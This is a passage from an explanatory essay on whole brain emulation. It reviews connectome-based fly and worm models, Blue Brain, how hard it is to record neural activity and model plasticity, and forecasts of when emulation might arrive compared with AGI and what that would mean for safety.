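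A team at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx", a fly body driven by a worm's connectome. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus suspects that Eon's fly body might also walk if it were connected to a random network. Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepts that the company's fly isn't a full copy.

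Turaga's criticism is strong for walking, because Eon's trained controllers would make the fly walk with almost any brain that sent a "go" signal. It is weaker for feeding, because shuffling the wiring destroyed the feeding response in the original model. Eon could settle much of the argument by running its virtual fly with shuffled wiring.

The release of the male fly's map in September 2026 prompted a wave of projects in which simulated flies play video games. In a Doom project that Gizmodo (2026) describes, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine cells receive a signal meant to make the fly learn. When another developer used the map to play Super Mario 64, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

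In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't have a working loop from sensation to action. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or ran the training through the connectome itself. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in these projects because the training produces the behavior. The male map includes the nerve cord, which should help researchers connect a brain model to a body more realistically, but he still considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

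### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, promised in a 2009 lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain project had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM. In 2015 his team published its best-known result, a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has roughly 2.8 million times as many neurons. The model reproduced some activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real tissue.

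The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, started in 2013 with European Union backing. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management, and Markram lost his leading role soon afterwards. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform for neuroscience, but did not simulate a human brain.

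The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung pointed out early on that nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a basic problem for brain simulations. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book, he credited Blue Brain with realistic neurons, each made of hundreds of compartments. But without a connectome, Markram's team assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch, and researchers had already found exceptions to that rule. Seung also complained that the project had no clear test of success. Markram had called a rival IBM simulation of a cat's brain a scam, and Seung asked how anyone could tell that Blue Brain was better.

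Blue Brain never had a connectome, so it is poor evidence about whether one is enough. It is more useful for judging forecasts, because a leading expert with a large budget missed his own deadline by a wide margin.

### Is the wiring enough?

Seung hypothesizes that "You are your connectome", though he qualifies this. An emulation would also need a model of each type of neuron, but a human brain has far fewer types than neurons, and the same models could work for everyone. Almost everything unique to a person would then be in the wiring.

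Seung considers the worm an exception. Its 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so the neuron models might contain more information than the wiring. Most of its neurons don't spike, and the original map didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Seung also says his hypothesis could be refuted if signals outside the synapses turn out to be critical.

In a 2012 debate with Seung, Anthony Movshon of New York University argued that the worm's connectome had been available for decades but hadn't, by itself, explained how the worm behaves, and had only given scientists a base for designing experiments. Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia, conceded in a 2015 *New York Times* essay that uploading might be possible in principle. But he argued that a synapse's behaviour depends on complex molecular machinery, which a wiring map doesn't record, and that rebuilding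 a mind might take thousands or even millions of years.

Michael Hendricks, who studies worms at McGill University, disagrees with Seung more directly. He thinks memories consist partly of the chemical state of each neuron and synapse. If so, two neurons of the same type are not interchangeable, and an emulation built from a library of standard models would not preserve the person.

Kenneth Hayworth, whose foundation ran the brain preservation prizes, thinks that static structure holds memory, specifically the pattern and strength of synapses. Synapse size is visible under an electron microscope, and larger synapses tend to be stronger. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their long-term memories. This is good evidence that those memories don't exist only as ongoing electrical activity. It doesn't rule out Hendricks's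 view, because molecules inside the cells survive the cooling too.

The worm results support Movshon's claim that wiring isn't enough, and the worm's neuropeptides are the kind of signal that Seung worried about. The fly results support a version of Seung's view, since a model with only one kind of neuron got most of its predictions right. But feeding and grooming are innate, and as Mineault notes, the wiring of flies is very similar from one animal to the next. Learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. The fly results are encouraging for a generic emulation, but they hardly bear on the dispute between Hendricks and Hayworth, which is about what makes one brain different from another.

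### Measuring what neurons do

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, thinks the document barely counts as a roadmap. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he objected that it concentrates on scanning structure and neglects "system identification". This means treating a piece of brain as a black box, recording its input and output signals, and working out a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. His example was Theodore Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which did this for a small part of the brain. Experience with the worm supports his objection, because researchers have had its structure for forty years and still lack the functions.

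But recording enough activity is very hard. Zanichelli and colleagues found no case of anyone recording 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers can image about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, but only a few times a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In flies, air-filled tubes in the brain scatter light and blur images. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or a little over 1% of the brain. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most.

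Schons estimates that a complete recording of a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second. The best current imaging records a million cells 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million data points a second, nearly a million times fewer. Living tissue also limits how much light and how many electrodes researchers can use.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules in small animals. Researchers would map the wiring of a worm, fish or fly, record the same animal's neural activity, and stimulate its neurons to see what each one affects. They would then train a model to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and chemical labels, and apply it to mammal brains whose activity nobody can fully record. This looks like the most plausible route to a human emulation, but it depends on the rules carrying over from small animals to people, which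 nobody has tested.

Koene's foundation, Carboncopies, is working on how to check such predictions. One idea is to generate artificial brain tissue in software, so that researchers can try to reconstruct it from simulated scans and compare the reconstruction with the original. In 2014 Koene also proposed tiny wireless sensors for recording throughout the brain. He suggested experiments that break tissue into small subsystems, model each one, and test whether the reassembled model behaves like the original tissue. He guessed then that a first draft of a fly emulation would take at least 15 to 17 years, which would be 2029 to 2031 at the earliest.

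### Plasticity and the memory prize

Plasticity, the brain's ability to change, is the least understood part of the problem. Without it, a brain might recall its past but couldn't form new memories. Seung lists four kinds of change: synapses become stronger or weaker, synapses appear and disappear, branches grow and retract, and new neurons form. Blue Brain included a version of the first. Models of the others are much cruder, and Zanichelli and colleagues report no substantial plasticity data even for the larval zebrafish, one of the easiest animals to image.

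A single scan shows the result of past changes but not the rules that produced them. New dyes may help by marking when a synapse gained or lost material, so that one scan would contain traces of several moments. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio described this possibility in a panel discussion on Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025).

The panel was about a $100,000 prize for anyone who can decode a "nontrivial" memory from a map of synapses. Hayworth's group, Aspirational Neuroscience, offers the prize, and nobody had won it by December 2025. One panellist guessed that even a complete mouse connectome wouldn't be enough to read out a memory easily. Researchers can often work out what a fly neuron represents by tracing it a short way back to the senses, but that path is much longer in a mouse's cortex.

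The panel's favourite candidate was the zebra finch, which learns a single song. One theory predicts that the song is stored as a chain of connected neurons. If so, a map of the right brain region might reveal how many syllables the song has and how long each one lasts. The panellist who suggested this test doubted that the chain exists. Others wanted a harder test, in which researchers use the map to distinguish between several memories in the same animal. For either test, researchers would have to separate the effects of learning from tracing errors and from ordinary differences between brains. They also don't know how precisely they need to measure each synapse. Knowing whether it is large or small might be enough, but some studies of the hippocampus suggest that much finer differences matter.

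## When do forecasters expect emulation, and would it come before AGI?

Published dates for the first human emulation range from the end of the 2030s to 2125, and forecasters used different methods to reach them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends in technology. Sandberg generated random scenarios from his own estimates in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* Schons, who led the 2025 report, reasoned from the cost and difficulty of each step.

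| Forecast | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | – | – | end of the 2030s |
| Schons, 2026 | fly or zebrafish, 2029–2034 | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Sandberg, 2014 | – | – | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |

### Sandberg's model

An emulation needs a fast enough computer, a scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg dates it by whichever of these comes last:

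T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Each run of the program draws the three dates at random:

- **Hardware:** The program picks a level of detail, usually close to compartment models, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware is ready when that budget buys enough speed, on an S-shaped curve that Sandberg fitted to past computing prices.
- **Scanning:** Serious work starts at some point within 30 years and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
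- **Neuroscience:** Work starts at the same time as scanning, but the finishing date varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In 100,000 runs of Sandberg's model, the median date for emulation was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures count only the runs in which emulation arrived; in 20% of runs, computers never became powerful enough. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote, estimated dates only for the hardware, so it is not the source of the 2064 date.

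The choice of price data affects which obstacle is overcome last more than it affects the date. With an older dataset, the median date moved only five years, to 2059, but neuroscience became the last obstacle in 51% of runs and hardware in 32%. The model is therefore weak evidence that computing will hold emulation back.

The 2025 report identifies data as the bottleneck. Schons argues that researchers lack the measurements to set each neuron's parameters, and that even 1980s computers could have run a simple model of a worm. Part of the disagreement comes from assumptions about detail. Sandberg used the roadmap's hardware requirements, which for compartment models are hundreds of times higher than the newer estimate. If the newer estimate is right, the date depends on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg had little evidence for how long either would take. He doubted that anyone could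 estimate progress in neuroscience, and called his inputs guesses. He has since called the report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update he has seen.

One of his warnings still applies. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies.

### What neuroscientists expect

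Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey between August and October 2024 and published it in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. They wrote to researchers who study engrams, the physical traces of memories, and to people with abstracts at a large computational neuroscience conference. The 312 respondents were 33 people from the engram group (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 from the conference group (7.3%). Because these rates were low, people with strong views on the subject may be over-represented, even though the team paid respondents $20 to $75.

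The median dates were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. These are 20, 40 and 100 years after 2025, which suggests that many respondents picked round numbers. The respondents know the biology well, but few work on emulation or have any record as forecasters.

Their answers about memory are more informative. The team asked them to imagine a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method that won the preservation prizes, along with plenty of recordings from other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that this would be enough, in theory, to create an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With recordings made from the same brain before death, the median rose to 62%.

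Respondents may be more deeply split than these medians suggest. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories from such a brain, the median probability was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, which is closer to Hayworth's position than to Hendricks's. But only 45.6% thought that a static map of a brain, even one showing individual molecules, would be enough to read out a specific memory.

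### Schons and Kurzweil

Schons's dates are much earlier, and he calls them optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, given about $100 million to bring scattered research together. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

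His forecast is also for a generic emulation, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular person would take longer. His budget for a human emulation is less than the $100 billion he estimates a first human connectome would cost at today's equipment prices, so it depends on scanning becoming much cheaper.

The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, gives the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. One of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two forecasts aren't independent. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so optimistic forecasts tend to come from the same small group.

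In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020. A graphics card at roughly that price managed about 3 × 10¹³ that year, some 300 times less. He also expected tiny robots to scan living brains from the inside by the late 2020s, and nobody is close to building them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that a living person's brain would be copied in the early 2040s. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029, first made in 1999, looks far better, but it is a poor reason to trust his uploading date because he has been worse at forecasting brain scanning.

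In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looked back at a 2014 collection of essays by leading neuroscientists and concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. The errors go in both directions. Markram's ten-year promise was far too optimistic, while Wellcome's 2023 budget for proofreading a mouse brain looked much too high two years later.

### Hanson's case that emulation would come first

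Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that emulation would come before other human-level AI. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers, or "ems". He compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. Engineers can do this without understanding the program, by writing software that makes the new machine behave like the old one. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he writes that emulating a brain would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model for every type of brain cell. He thought all three would probably arrive within roughly a century.

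Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to take much longer. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson expected a substantial gap between the arrival of emulations (ems) and designed AI catching up. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so the three centuries of progress that designed AI might need amount to about 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months, but ems running much faster than humans would experience at least ten centuries in that time. Hanson argued that even large numbers of em researchers would not close the gap almost at once, because most innovation happens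 outside formal research and adding researchers brings diminishing returns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson in 2008 on the blog they shared, disagreed with him and expected designed AI to come before emulation. He thought scientists would understand parts of the brain long before they could copy all of it, and that someone would use that partial knowledge to design an AI. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* adds that even if emulation came first, designed AI would become overwhelmingly important as soon as the emulations invented it.

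Hanson's extrapolation of slow AI progress, which in 2016 gave the field two to four centuries to go, has failed because AI has since advanced faster than it implied. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, September 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who describes his view as an updated version of the sceptical position of 2006. Aaronson thinks the singularity "has already started", though very unevenly, and doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

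Forecasts of AGI have moved accordingly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 before much of the recent progress, gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Neuroscientists' median for a human emulation is 2125, 78 years later. Schons's date for emulation, the late 2040s, is close to the AI researchers' date for AGI, but this compares an optimistic forecast with a fairly old and cautious one.

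Yudkowsky was therefore right that designed AI would be ahead, but the mechanism he proposed contributed little. Today's leading systems came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and their designers took very little from brain scans. His mechanism could still matter if language models stop improving. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that superintelligence will come from brain-like algorithms instead, but estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to it.

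Hanson's comparison with moving software has held up better than his AI forecast. The fly model predicted some behaviour without anyone understanding the whole brain. But the comparison understates how hard emulation has been. Work on emulating the worm is stuck on the third item in his list, because nobody has good models of the worm's cells.

Hanson has been slow to change his mind about AI. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away. A few years later, when GPT-3 was the leading language model, he gave a median of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He argued that impressive demonstrations have misled people every decade since 1950, so he prefers to watch the share of income that AI earns. That measure would detect AGI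 only after businesses were using it. The topic list for a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, mentions full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years. Hanson was still presenting the emulation scenario in a 2026 talk, *The Age of EM*, but he doesn't seem to have publicly restated which he expects first.

### Would emulations make AGI safer?

Some AI safety researchers hope for emulations because an emulated person would start with human values. They could copy a trusted person many times and ask the copies to do safety research or supervise other AI. Schons began studying emulation partly for this reason, but says he is now less sure about it because AI is advancing so fast.

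The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, examined the idea of hastening emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its favour, he noted that we understand human abilities better than those of a new kind of AI, and that emulations might inherit human motives. A world that already had emulations might therefore handle the arrival of superintelligent AI more safely.

Bostrom worried that research aimed at emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person's character, and which he considered especially dangerous. He also worried that the transition to emulation would itself be risky, and that humanity would still have to get through the arrival of designed AI afterwards. He concluded that developing emulation first looks attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about our chances of handling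 AI directly.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the first worry to argue against the research. It accepts that a finished human emulation would be extremely valuable, but argues that getting between 5% and 95% of the way there would be harmful, because AI companies could use what researchers had learned about how brains think and learn. It argues that using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make this worse, since the result would become more capable without becoming more human. The essay allows that mapping connections may be an exception, because a wiring map doesn't reveal the brain's learning rules.

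This argument was stronger when AI progress looked slow. Companies now make rapid progress without copying the brain, so partial knowledge of the brain would probably add little unless AI needs brain-like algorithms. The 2026 LessWrong post that gave the earlier chip estimates includes a rough calculation that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

That post is still pessimistic about emulation as a safety measure, for different reasons. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, which is too soon for emulation on almost any forecast. An emulation running on 20,000 chips would also cost about $40,000 an hour. It could run at perhaps five times human speed at most, because the chips must exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. An hour's worth of human work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared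 with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

An emulation might also be hard to trust. Drugs, hormones and small genetic differences can change how a person thinks and feels, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone who was drunk or mentally ill. This would be difficult to check in advance, especially for behaviour over months or years.

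The best case for the research, according to the post, is a world that pauses AI development and uses the time to build emulations. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months to develop. The probability that finishing Δ months sooner allows emulation to be completed before the pause collapses, when it otherwise wouldn't have been, is about hΔe^(−hT), which is at most Δ/(eT). The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so this probability is below 1% even in the most favourable case. The author also puts the chance that emulations are useful and countries agree on a pause at only 1%.

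The cost and timing arguments are persuasive if AI development continues at roughly its current pace. The 1% estimate is much less reliable because it comes from multiplying several guesses about politics. A long pause in AI development would also remove the objection that emulations would come too late.

### How much could AGI speed emulation up?

Sandberg's model takes no account of AGI. If AGI arrives in the 2030s and greatly accelerates science, 2064 could be decades too late.

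Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that the gains would multiply across the whole process. Dozens of steps depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue at speeds set by chemistry. The work also relies on practical skills that take years in a laboratory to learn. New findings could add steps, for instance if modelling a neuron turned out to require hundreds of chemical labels instead of a few.

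The LessWrong post assumes, more boldly, that superintelligent AI removes every delay except the physical ones. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to form working synapses, so experiments on how synapses change can't go faster than that. Researchers would then want to test the whole process on at least one mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for a molecule they had missed. Preparing human tissue would take several more weeks, even with unlimited equipment. The post estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

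Even a year from AGI to emulation looks optimistic. A one-year scan would need far more microscopes than manufacturers can supply, and a three-month scan would need four times as many. Someone would have to build new factories before the scan, while the experiments and mouse trials were under way. Several years seems more likely, unless AGI transforms manufacturing as quickly as it transforms research. Someone would also have to want an emulation enough to pay for it when cheaper AI could already do the same work.
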